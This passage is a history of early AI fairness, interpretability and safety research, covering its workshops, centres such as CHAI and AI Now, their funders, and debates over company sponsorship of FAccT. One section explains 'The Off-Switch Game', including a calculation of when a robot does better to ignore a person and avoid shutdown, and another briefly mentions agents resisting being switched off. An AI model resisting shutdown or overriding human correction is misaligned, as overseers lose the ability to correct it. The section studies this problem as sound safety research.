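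Krakovna gave a talk at the symposium on what interpretability could do for long-term safety. If researchers want an agent that does not resist being switched off, it would help to see whether the agent represents its off-switch internally and whether that representation affects its decisions. Most methods of the time produced pictures of what a network responds to, and abstract concepts such as irreversibility are hard to show in a picture. She also thought researchers could give the vague term "interpretability" a purpose by defining it as whatever understanding helps to keep a system safe.

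Researchers who, like Caruana, favoured intelligible models disagreed about whether such models were less accurate. In his 2018 talk *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University denied that there is a general trade-off. The Long Beach organisers had launched a competition in which entrants had to explain an opaque model that predicted who would repay a loan, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Rudin's team instead submitted a model simple enough to need no separate explanation and found it about as accurate as the opaque ones. Her argument is strongest for data like FICO's, where every column already has a clear meaning, and weaker for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, which nobody has managed with a short list of rules.

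### Testing the explanations

Many explanations did badly once researchers began to test them. At another NIPS workshop that week, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wallach and three colleagues presented experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely, and they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had more to read.

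Two of the papers at WHI in Stockholm tested the interpretability methods themselves. "On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" showed that tiny changes to an input could produce quite different explanations from LIME and similar methods, even when the model's answer hardly changed. For "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks", Sara Hooker, Kim and colleagues tested methods that rank the pixels of a picture by importance. They deleted the pixels each method ranked highest, retrained the network on the damaged pictures and measured how far its accuracy fell. The retraining matters because a network that has never seen pictures with holes may fail on them for that reason alone. Accuracy should have dropped sharply if a method had found the important pixels, but for several popular methods it dropped no more than when the researchers deleted pixels at random.

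The vocabulary did not improve much either. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, wrote that growing interest had caused "considerable confusion". They proposed judging an explanation by how accurate the model is, how faithfully the explanation describes it, and whether the explanation is useful to its audience. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reminded newcomers that statisticians had been fitting readable formulas for 200 years. Rudin and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), objected that the new label "explainable AI" had absorbed an older field, so that papers on explaining black boxes and papers on avoiding them used each other's terms. They wrote that the literature was hard to follow "even for us". Definitions of fairness also conflicted, but they were formulas, so Chouldechova and Kleinberg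 could prove the conflict, whereas interpretability researchers had few formulas precise enough for such a proof.

WHI held its fifth meeting in 2020. Since then, researchers have put much of their effort into language models and into working out what their internal parts compute. Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", led such work at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team.

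## Which research centres were founded, and who paid for them?

Workshops cost little because their organisers already drew salaries elsewhere. Between 2012 and 2017, universities, companies, foundations and the British government set up organisations that paid people to study the safety and social effects of AI. Belfield, who worked at one of them, lists eight that appeared between December 2015 and November 2017. Belfield's list also includes FAT/ML, which the table omits because it was a workshop with no staff or premises. The table adds four other groups.

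| Date | Centre or group | Host | Founders or first leaders | First funding | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | University of Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Gifts, including from Tallinn | Threats to human survival, including AI |
| 2014 | Data & Society | Independent, New York | danah boyd | Microsoft | Social effects of data and automation |
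| By 2017 | FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) | Microsoft Research, New York | Hanna Wallach, Kate Crawford and others | Microsoft | Fairness and transparency |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Independent non-profit, San Francisco | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | $1 billion pledged, far less received | Building advanced AI that benefits everyone |
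| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | University of California, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | $5.56 million from Open Philanthropy | Machines that learn what people want |
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Independent non-profit | Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Undisclosed sum from these companies | Good practice in industry |
| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Huw Price | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | Risks and benefits of AI, near and distant |
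| November 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League | Began at the MIT Media Lab | Joy Buolamwini | Unclear | Bias in face analysis; campaigning |
| 2017 | Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group (AFOG) | Berkeley's School of Information | Jenna Burrell, Deirdre Mulligan | Gift from Google | Fairness and secrecy, across disciplines |
| October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society | DeepMind, London | Verity Harding, Sean Legassick | DeepMind | Ethics and social effects of AI |
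| November 2017 | AI Now Institute | New York University | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Foundations, Microsoft Research and DeepMind | Social effects of AI; accountability |
| November 2017 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | UK government | Ministers | UK government | Advice on policy |

Some of these grew out of events or older centres. Crawford and Whittaker ran a symposium called "AI Now" with the White House in July 2016, sixteen months before they opened the institute. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped write the proposal that won the money for CFI.

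The University of Cambridge (2016) introduced CFI as "the first centre of its kind" to examine both the risks and benefits of AI, in the short and long term. In *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, NYU Tandon later called AI Now the first institute of its kind devoted to the social implications of AI, although Data & Society had been working on the subject in the same city for three years.

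### What can a centre do that a workshop cannot?

A doctoral student who becomes interested in a new subject at a workshop still needs a supervisor, several years of pay and some prospect of a job afterwards. A research centre can offer all three, and it can hire people from other disciplines who would never submit a paper to NIPS.

Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Its staff expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let people already in the field spend more time on it. They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject as part of machine learning. From studying other fields, they had the impression that philanthropists who build a new field very often do so by founding academic centres.

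Open Philanthropy's grant mattered because Russell's other funding was smaller or already committed. He had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA. That money could not have supported a centre that he thought could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually $7 million a year. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy's staff decided not to wait for the result. They believed a long commitment would help with recruitment, and they knew of no other funder likely to offer much soon.

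They also wrote down a forecast, which few funders do. They gave a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. Reputation with an adviser is a rather weak test of quality, because the advisers and the researchers they judged belonged to a small circle. Jacob Steinhardt, who was one of these advisers by 2017, ran the workshops on reliable machine learning with one of Russell's doctoral students.

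In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 over two years for UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, CHAI planned to use the money to support research by graduate students and postdocs.

Centres can still close, because they depend on both a host and funders for longer than the few months, at most, that a workshop does. Oxford shut the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after nearly 19 years, following a long dispute between the institute and the philosophy faculty that housed it.

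### From the reliability workshops to CHAI

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, ran workshops with Steinhardt. Two of the later organisers, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, were also at Berkeley, and Dragan was one of CHAI's co-principal investigators. So people from CHAI helped organise every workshop in the series after the first, and Open Philanthropy was paying for the centre.

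"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, took up the problem of an agent that resists being switched off, which Nate Soares and colleagues had raised in Austin. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the first version appeared on 24 November 2016, three months after CHAI opened and two weeks before the Barcelona workshop. Abbeel and Dragan were co-principal investigators at the centre.

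They gave a robot three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. The robot does not know how much the action is worth to the person, a quantity they called *U*. If the person knows *U* and stops the robot only when *U* is negative, waiting is worth

E[max(*U*, 0)],

which is never less than E[*U*], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off.

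In an invented example, the robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth +10 and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will block the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the off-switch working.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth only 6 − 10*e*, and once *e* exceeds 0.4 the robot does better to ignore the person. Soares and his colleagues had wanted an agent that accepts correction even when it has drawn the wrong conclusions, so this was at best a partial answer. But it was precise enough for CHAI's students to extend, which they did the next year in "Inverse Reward Design".

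### From FAT/ML to a group that Google paid for

Elsewhere on the Berkeley campus, Burrell and Mulligan ran AFOG with a gift from Google's Trust & Safety department. Its members met every two weeks during the 2017–18 academic year. On 15 June 2018 they held a day of panels called "Algorithms are Opaque and Unfair: Now What?". *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) describes the event.

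Three of the panellists had taken part in the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal. Moritz Hardt, who had organised it with Solon Barocas, was now a professor at Berkeley. Joshua Kroll worked at the School of Information and helped write up the first panel. Michael Tschantz, who had reported on Google's job advertisements, spoke about auditing. Google's money had made it possible for AFOG to give some of the FAT/ML circle a regular place to meet.

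Google helped to pay for the event, and two of its employees, Allison Woodruff and Jen Gennai, organised it with Burrell, Mulligan and the postdoc Daniel Kluttz. Each of the four panels included a Google employee. Tschantz discussed how to audit algorithms on a panel with one Google employee as a member and another as moderator.

The write-up reads as critical rather than promotional. The panellists argued that no single formula could make a system fair, and that a fair algorithm cannot repair an unfair institution. Their example was cash bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail regardless of the algorithm's output. Another example, how a search engine should answer "Did the Holocaust happen?", was embarrassing for Google in particular. Burrell and colleagues also warned that making face recognition more accurate for minorities might make surveillance easier. They included labour organising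 among the possible remedies, two months after some 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the company's work for the Pentagon.

### Who had the money?

The main funders wanted different things. The Leverhulme Trust made one large grant and left the subject broad. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, the trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Price responded with a plan that brought together philosophers, social scientists and engineers at four universities. CFI's first projects included autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy. Russell's $1.5 million from Leverhulme went to Berkeley, one of CFI's four partners.

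Open Philanthropy had the narrower purpose of reducing the risks of advanced AI. It made its choice as much for Russell as for the project, because its staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed as focused on those risks.

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was closer to the interests of FAT/ML. It began in January 2017 with $27 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network each gave $10 million, and the rest came from the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center received much of the money. The initiative also supported AI Now and the first FAT* conference, as did the MacArthur Foundation.

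Companies paid in three ways. They hired researchers directly, as Microsoft did for FATE and DeepMind for Ethics & Society. They gave money to outside groups such as Data & Society and AFOG. And they set up the Partnership on AI. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) said it would be a forum for open discussion of the technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, appeared at the announcement with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Yann LeCun of Facebook, among others. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that the companies had promised several years of funding without giving a figure, and that the organisation was meant to be "fiercely independent".

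The line between company money and other money was not very clear, because several private funders had made their fortunes in technology. Most of Open Philanthropy's funds came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Pierre Omidyar had founded eBay, and Tallinn had helped to build Skype. Leverhulme and MacArthur were unusual among the large private funders because their endowments came from soap and insurance rather than technology.

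OpenAI's founders announced by far the largest sum. In their launch text, reposted by the Future of Life Institute (2015), they said that Musk, Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other donors had together committed $1 billion. They expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide.

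By March 2024 the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, roughly 13% of the announced $1 billion, according to OpenAI (2024). OpenAI published these figures in answer to a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a motive to understate his share, but no motive to admit that the full $1 billion never arrived. Its founders had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. In late 2017 they and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. Musk withheld money during the argument, and Hoffman paid the salaries.

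### Who paid for FAT*?

ACM FAccT lists five funders for the first FAT* conference, held in February 2018: the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. It doesn't give amounts. Google and Facebook were among the companies whose products the attendees were most likely to study.

Much better figures exist for 2022, because Barocas and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt reviewed the conference's finances for its executive committee. Their *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023) puts 2022 sponsorship at $365,000. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate, a foundation set up by Omidyar, gave $75,000 each. The Sloan Foundation gave $20,000. MacArthur, Twitter, LG and the Korean company Naver gave $10,000 each, and Microsoft gave $5,000. Companies supplied 71% of the total.

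Sponsorship covered nearly half the cost of the conference, and registration fees less than a quarter. The organisers spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants and another $80,000 on a diversity programme and a community keynote. Fees did not even cover the basics. The venue, streaming, online platform, event management and the ACM's charge came to $336,500 and fees to $187,000, a gap of about $150,000. (Barocas and Hildebrandt put the gap at nearly $200,000, apparently by counting speakers' costs as well.)

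FAccT relied more on foundation funding than most computer science conferences did. Klaudia Jaźwińska of Princeton examined the sponsors of 25 leading conferences and found no non-profit organisation or government science agency among the ten largest sponsors.

### Did company money shape the research?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), researchers at Toronto and Harvard, compared technology companies to tobacco companies. From 1954 the tobacco industry paid for research through a council with distinguished scientific advisers. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking, because the lawyers who controlled the money rejected proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies were in a position to influence AI ethics in the same way, but did not claim that the companies intended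 to. The tobacco industry's intentions became known only when courts forced it to release its files.

A study of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto used their websites and CVs to look for grants and awards from 14 companies. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015 and whose funding could be determined, 19, or 58%, had received money directly from at least one of the companies. Including doctoral funding and past jobs, such as internships and consulting, raised the share to 32 of 33.

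These numbers show that company funding was widespread, but not that companies favoured ethics research or distorted it. By the same count, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on any kind of AI had company funding, which is also 58%. Abdalla and Abdalla included that group because companies' general interest in AI might explain the result, and it seems to explain all of it. They also could not determine the funding of 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The wider measure also makes no distinction between a professor who did one company internship as a student and one whose whole laboratory depends on a company's grants.

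Abdalla and Abdalla's evidence from the conferences has a similar weakness. They found that Google sponsored FAT* in each of its first three years, and that Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent connection to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, organised by heads of AI at big banks. But Abdalla and Abdalla did not check NeurIPS workshops on other subjects, and workshops on almost any subject might have had similar connections.

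The critics' case against the Partnership on AI was stronger, because some of the evidence came from its own members. One member complained that no non-profit, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had "any power in this partnership". The human-rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020, after finding no sign that the partnership had changed the attitude of its member companies.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, examined a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software made by the company Pymetrics. Christo Wilson, who had co-chaired the first FAT* programme committee, led the audit with colleagues. Pymetrics gave Wilson's team money and access to its source code, and the team agreed to test only certain criteria. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Young and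 colleagues thought FAccT had in effect certified the product by accepting the paper.

Outsiders rarely see a company's source code, and Wilson's team described its arrangement with Pymetrics openly. These points justify the arrangement as a way to check whether the software did what Pymetrics said it did. But the agreement did not cover whether employers should use such tests to select people, which a job applicant might ask first.

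Young and colleagues based their general argument on evidence from medicine. Medical reviewers have compared hundreds of drug trials and found that those paid for by a manufacturer favour its product more often than others do, even when the methods are sound. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI ethics, where it would be harder because a paper about fairness has no simple equivalent of a drug that works or fails.

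In the clearest case of interference, Google used its power as an employer rather than as a sponsor. In late 2020 its managers told Timnit Gebru, who had moved there from Microsoft, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru objected and lost her job. FAccT published the paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in March 2021, and the conference's organisers suspended Google's sponsorship the same month. No rule about conference sponsorship could have limited Google's power as an employer, and Google gained nothing from being a sponsor.

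"Gender Shades" also counts against a simple version of the complaint. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published Microsoft's error rates, at a conference that Google and Facebook had helped fund. Critics can answer that Gebru and Buolamwini asked companies to improve a product rather than abandon it, and that money mainly influences which questions researchers never ask. That is plausible, and it fits early fairness research's focus on formulas. But computer scientists also have their own reasons to like formulas, and the critics have not separated those reasons from the influence of money.

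### How did the conference respond?

In 2021 a group of FAccT members sent the executive committee a letter of concern. The steering committee then voted on possible sponsors for 2022, rejecting Google and Meta but accepting DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt conceded that such votes tend to punish whichever company has been in the news, even if others are much like it, but they expected detailed criteria to create more problems than they solved.

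They wrote in their review that sponsors might distort the research agenda, gain a good reputation they didn't deserve, put off people who did not want to be seen endorsing them, or gain influence over a conference that could not survive without them. They also reported that 18 of the 72 members of the steering committee had ties to companies that often act as sponsors. The 72 included David Robinson, who had brought the views of civil-rights groups to the Montreal workshop in 2014 and now worked at OpenAI. Barocas, who had joined Microsoft Research, also had a tie.

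They gave four reasons to go on taking company money. It pays for students and people from poorer countries to attend. It works as a kind of tax on the firms that cause many of the problems under discussion. Foundations often live on technology fortunes and invest in technology shares, so their money is tied to the industry too. And an academic conference that competes for foundation grants may take them from civil-society groups that cannot go to companies. The last argument is the strongest. The tax argument is weaker because the payment is voluntary, and a company can stop as soon as it dislikes the conference.

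Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and all contributions go into a common fund. A company that pays $75,000 gets thanks from the stage, its logo on signs at the venue, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. It cannot buy a place on the programme or hold recruiting events. The organisers must present the budget at an open meeting. Sponsors need approval, but the rules favour acceptance because the steering committee votes only if at least two members object. As recently as 2023, every new sponsor faced a vote.

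Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* cites the policy as a good example, and the Association for Computational Linguistics adapted its own policy from it. But the policy addresses only part of the criticism, because the executive committee had told Barocas and Hildebrandt to consider sponsorship of the conference and leave out sponsored research. Abdalla and Abdalla had counted sponsored research, and Young and colleagues had objected to it in the Pymetrics case.

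### What became of the centres?

OpenAI has changed the most. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The original non-profit took a stake of about 26% in the new corporation. Researchers at the other centres now study OpenAI, among other companies.

CHAI received about $11.4 million more from Open Philanthropy in 2021, twice its founding grant, and was still holding its annual workshop in 2025. Dragan went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind.

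The Partnership on AI had over 90 members in 2020 (Belfield, 2020). It added 13 partners in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and in October 2026 it announced eight more that work on mental health and well-being. Its income no longer comes only from companies. In May 2026 it reported a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a joint fund whose backers include MacArthur and the Omidyar Network (Partnership on AI, 2026).

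InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among AI Now's past funders and reports that the institute now refuses donations from companies whose products it examines. As of June 2024, AI Now relied on grants from foundations, including Ford, Open Society and Luminate. Both founders have left, Whittaker to run the messaging service Signal, and the institute is no longer part of New York University.

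Data & Society is still an independent institute. Burrell, one of AFOG's two founders, left Berkeley in 2021 to direct its research, and Mulligan, the other founder, went to work at the White House in 2023. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League has become more of a campaigning group and has recently opposed face recognition at American airports.

The groups inside larger organisations had less control over their future. Microsoft kept FATE, but in 2023 it laid off a separate team that had advised its product designers on ethics. DeepMind stopped presenting Ethics & Society as a separate unit and spread such work across the company. In February 2024, the British government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

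In November 2023, the University of Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity to house CSER, CFI and a third centre, according to the directory entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute still listed both CSER and CFI in the summer of 2026. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* had described CFI's programme as a decade's work, and that decade ended in October 2026.

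## What part did early-career researchers play?

Many of the people these centres hired had already organised workshops, often before they had a permanent job. The organisers' careers suggest that young researchers brought fairness, safety and transparency to the conferences, but give less support to the idea that senior researchers stayed out of it.

### Who organised the workshops?

The table lists the 18 people who organised seven early workshops: the first FAT/ML, the three on reliable machine learning, "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", and the two interpretability workshops of 2016. It gives the position each person held when they first helped to run one of these workshops. An early-career researcher here means a doctoral student, a postdoctoral researcher, or someone within about five years of the doctorate.

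| Organiser | Workshops | Position | Doctorate | Early-career? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solon Barocas | FAT/ML 2014 | Postdoc, Princeton | 2014 | Yes |
| Moritz Hardt | FAT/ML 2014 | Researcher, IBM | 2011 | Yes |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Reliability 2016 (twice) and 2017; Aligned AI 2017 | Doctoral student, Stanford | Not yet | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Reliability 2016 (NIPS) and 2017; Aligned AI 2017 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Not yet | Yes |
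| Adrian Weller | Reliability 2016 (twice) and 2017 | Research fellow, Cambridge | 2014 | Yes |
| Percy Liang | Reliability 2016 (twice) | Assistant professor, Stanford | 2011 | Just |
| Thomas Dietterich | Reliability 2016 (ICML) | Professor, Oregon State | 1984 | No |
| Andrew Critch | Reliability 2016 (ICML) | Researcher, MIRI | 2013 | Yes |
| Jessica Taylor | Reliability 2016 (ICML) | Researcher, MIRI | None | No |
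| David Duvenaud | Reliability 2016 (NIPS); Aligned AI 2017 | Assistant professor, Toronto | 2014 | Yes |
| Smitha Milli | Reliability 2017 | Student, Berkeley | Not yet | Yes |
| David Krueger | Aligned AI 2017 | Doctoral student, Montreal | Not yet | Yes |
| Anca Dragan | Aligned AI 2017 | Assistant professor, Berkeley | 2015 | Yes |
| Been Kim | Interpretability 2016 (twice) | Researcher, Allen Institute for AI | 2015 | Yes |
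| Dmitry Malioutov | Interpretability 2016 (ICML) | Researcher, IBM | 2008 | No |
| Kush Varshney | Interpretability 2016 (ICML) | Researcher, IBM | 2010 | No |
| Andrew Gordon Wilson | Interpretability 2016 (NIPS) | Assistant professor, Cornell | 2014 | Yes |
| William Herlands | Interpretability 2016 (NIPS) | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon | Not yet | Yes |

Fourteen of the 18, or 78%, were early-career. Two cases are arguable. Liang, who is counted, reached the five-year limit in 2016. Taylor was at the start of her career but is not counted, because she had a master's degree and was not studying for a doctorate. The share would be 72% if neither were counted and 83% if both were.

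The early-career share depends more on how the new assistant professors are counted. Liang, Duvenaud, Dragan and Wilson had recently finished their doctorates, but they had research groups and students of their own. If they count as established, the share falls to 10 of 18, or 56%. Some of their students are also in the table. Liang supervised Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), and Dragan advised Hadfield-Menell together with Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. So at three of the four safety workshops, a student and one of their supervisors were both organisers.

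Junior organisers were also not unusual. Students did much of the work for workshops on every subject, usually alongside someone well known. According to NeurIPS's 2014 workshop book, Ankur Parikh and Avneesh Saluja, doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, ran a workshop on language with two of the university's professors on the same day as the first FAT/ML. Kevin Swersky, a doctoral student at Toronto, helped to run another with Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior professor at Cambridge. The ICML (2017) programme includes a workshop on reproducible research that three students from Montreal organised with Joelle Pineau and two other senior researchers.

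Five of the seven workshops in the table had only early-career organisers, with no well-known person among them. Two of these, FAT/ML in 2014 and the reliability workshop in Sydney, did not even have an assistant professor among their organisers.

### Why could they do it?

Workshops were cheap to run and could draw their audience from people already attending the conference. Cathy O'Neil reported on her blog, mathbabe, that the Montreal meeting had attracted "tons of nerds", most of whom were presumably in the city for NIPS.

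It also helped Hardt and Barocas that nobody else was running workshops on these subjects. They needed only one room, while the deep learning workshop that day took up four and had Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng among its four organisers. A student proposing a rival deep learning workshop would have had to explain to the workshop chairs what it would add.

The third reason was the job market. Belfield quotes a 2018 newspaper report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A student could therefore spend a month on an unfashionable subject and still expect a good job if the work came to nothing. This applied much more to people with a record in machine learning, such as Steinhardt, than to someone like Barocas, who had trained in another field.

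### Barocas and Hardt

Barocas took his doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University. By December 2014 he was at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and had helped to run two conferences, "Governing Algorithms" in New York in 2013 and one on web privacy at Princeton in 2014. His research on how machine learning can discriminate unintentionally had won a best-paper award at a conference of privacy scholars, but few people at NIPS would have heard of him.

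Hardt had the standing in computer science that Barocas lacked. According to NCWIT's *Moritz Hardt*, he finished a doctorate in computer science at Princeton in 2011 and then worked at IBM on the principles behind learning algorithms. He had known about fairness since 2010, when he interned with Cynthia Dwork. In the *Acknowledgments* to a textbook he later wrote with Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, Hardt says he is "indebted" to Dwork for introducing him to the topic.

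Barocas and Hardt could each speak to people the other could not easily reach. Barocas knew the lawyers and social scientists, and Hardt could turn their worries into questions that machine-learning researchers would recognise as research.

Both careers moved quickly. Hardt went to Google in 2015 and then to Berkeley. Barocas went to Microsoft Research as a postdoc, according to the World Science Festival, and then to Cornell. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recall in *About the book* that each of them taught a course on fairness and ethics in the autumn of 2017, and that Barocas and Hardt gave a tutorial at NIPS that year. The two had gone from a one-day workshop to teaching the whole conference in three years.

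When FAT* opened in February 2018, its general chair, Barocas, and one of its programme chairs, Sorelle Friedler, were assistant professors, according to ACM FAccT's press release. Only Barocas was still early-career by the five-year rule, because Friedler had finished her doctorate in 2011.

### Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell

Steinhardt was in a safer position than most students. He had been a Hertz Fellow since 2012, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, and that fellowship gives doctoral students several years of funding and a free choice of subject. His publication list, in *Jacob Steinhardt*, has eight papers at machine-learning conferences between 2012 and 2015. Judging by their titles, none was about AI safety. If the field had dismissed safety as a fad, he would still have had a good record in statistics and learning theory.

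In June 2015 Steinhardt wrote an essay on the short-term and long-term challenges of making AI systems safe. A year later he ran the first reliability workshop and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". While a student, he also worked part-time as a consultant for Open Philanthropy, which he thanked as one of three sponsors in his call for papers for the Barcelona workshop. Few students have such close ties to a funder, and this makes it hard to tell his own initiative from Open Philanthropy's strategy.

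Hadfield-Menell owed more to his advisers. Russell, one of them, was the best-known advocate of AI safety in academic computer science, and the two spoke at the same series of talks in 2016. According to FHI, Russell's recent paper on how a machine can learn a person's goals and Hadfield-Menell's talk on corrigibility inspired "lots of interest and discussion" there. That autumn Hadfield-Menell joined Steinhardt's team for the Barcelona workshop, and he was listed first among the organisers of the next two workshops. He was a student throughout, and submitted his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), more than three years after the last workshop.

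The students did the organising, but the direction of the research came at least partly from senior researchers. Russell had been arguing publicly for a change in the aims of AI before Hadfield-Menell organised anything.

### Buolamwini and Gebru

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when she noticed that face-detection software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. "Gender Shades" grew out of her 2017 master's thesis. Timnit Gebru finished a doctorate in computer vision under Fei-Fei Li at Stanford the same year and joined the FATE group at Microsoft Research as a postdoc.

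Their audit needed no laboratory or permission from the companies, because the portraits were on parliamentary websites and anyone could pay to use the three programs. The hard part was thinking to test darker-skinned women as a separate group, and then labeling the faces carefully. A student could do this as well as a professor, and the result was simple enough for a newspaper to print.

Gebru told *MIT Technology Review* in February 2018 that she had once counted the Black people at NIPS, a conference with thousands of participants, and found six. In 2017 she and Rediet Abebe, a doctoral student at Cornell, founded Black in AI to help more Black researchers into the field. Like FAT/ML, it began as a NIPS workshop, held in Long Beach on 8 December 2017. Abebe later became the first Black woman to earn a computer science doctorate from Cornell.

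Canada refused or delayed visas for many participants in Black in AI's 2018 workshop in Montreal, especially those from African countries. In 2019 it refused visas to 24 more researchers from Africa and South America. The organisers of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, chose Addis Ababa for their 2020 meeting, but the pandemic forced them to hold it online.

Foundations began funding Black in AI after it had already formed. The MacArthur Foundation gave it $10,000 for the 2018 workshop, $150,000 in 2019 for long-term planning and $300,000 in 2020. Black in AI then developed a programme to help students apply to graduate school, and supported more than 200 applicants in the 2021 season.

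### How NIPS became NeurIPS

A campaign over the name of the NIPS conference ran through 2018. The acronym had long attracted sexual jokes, and an unofficial event before the 2017 conference had chosen an acronym that played on the same joke. In December 2017 the statistician Kristian Lum, who worked on predictive policing, published an account of sexual harassment by senior men at academic conferences, including when she was a graduate student, which made the jokes look like part of a larger problem.

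The conference's board polled past participants about a new name. In October 2018 it announced that it would keep the old one because the poll had shown no clear consensus. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a research director at the chip company Nvidia, responded with a petition under the slogan #ProtestNIPS. In November the board relented and adopted the abbreviation "NeurIPS", but kept the full name.

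Students and junior researchers signed and publicised the petition, but its leader, Anandkumar, was an insider whom the board could not easily ignore. She was a full professor, and ICML lists her as one of its two workshop chairs in 2017.

### What did they risk?

The best-documented trouble came from confronting powerful people or companies rather than from proposing workshops. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate at Toronto, published their second audit in January 2019, Amazon publicly disputed their methods. An attack from one of the field's largest employers could have ended a student's prospects. Dozens of AI researchers, including Bengio, signed a letter defending the work. Gebru was already well known when she lost her job at Google over a paper in 2020.

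Belfield points out that technology companies often make employees sign agreements that stop them from speaking publicly, even after they leave. So the known cases are probably only some of the total.

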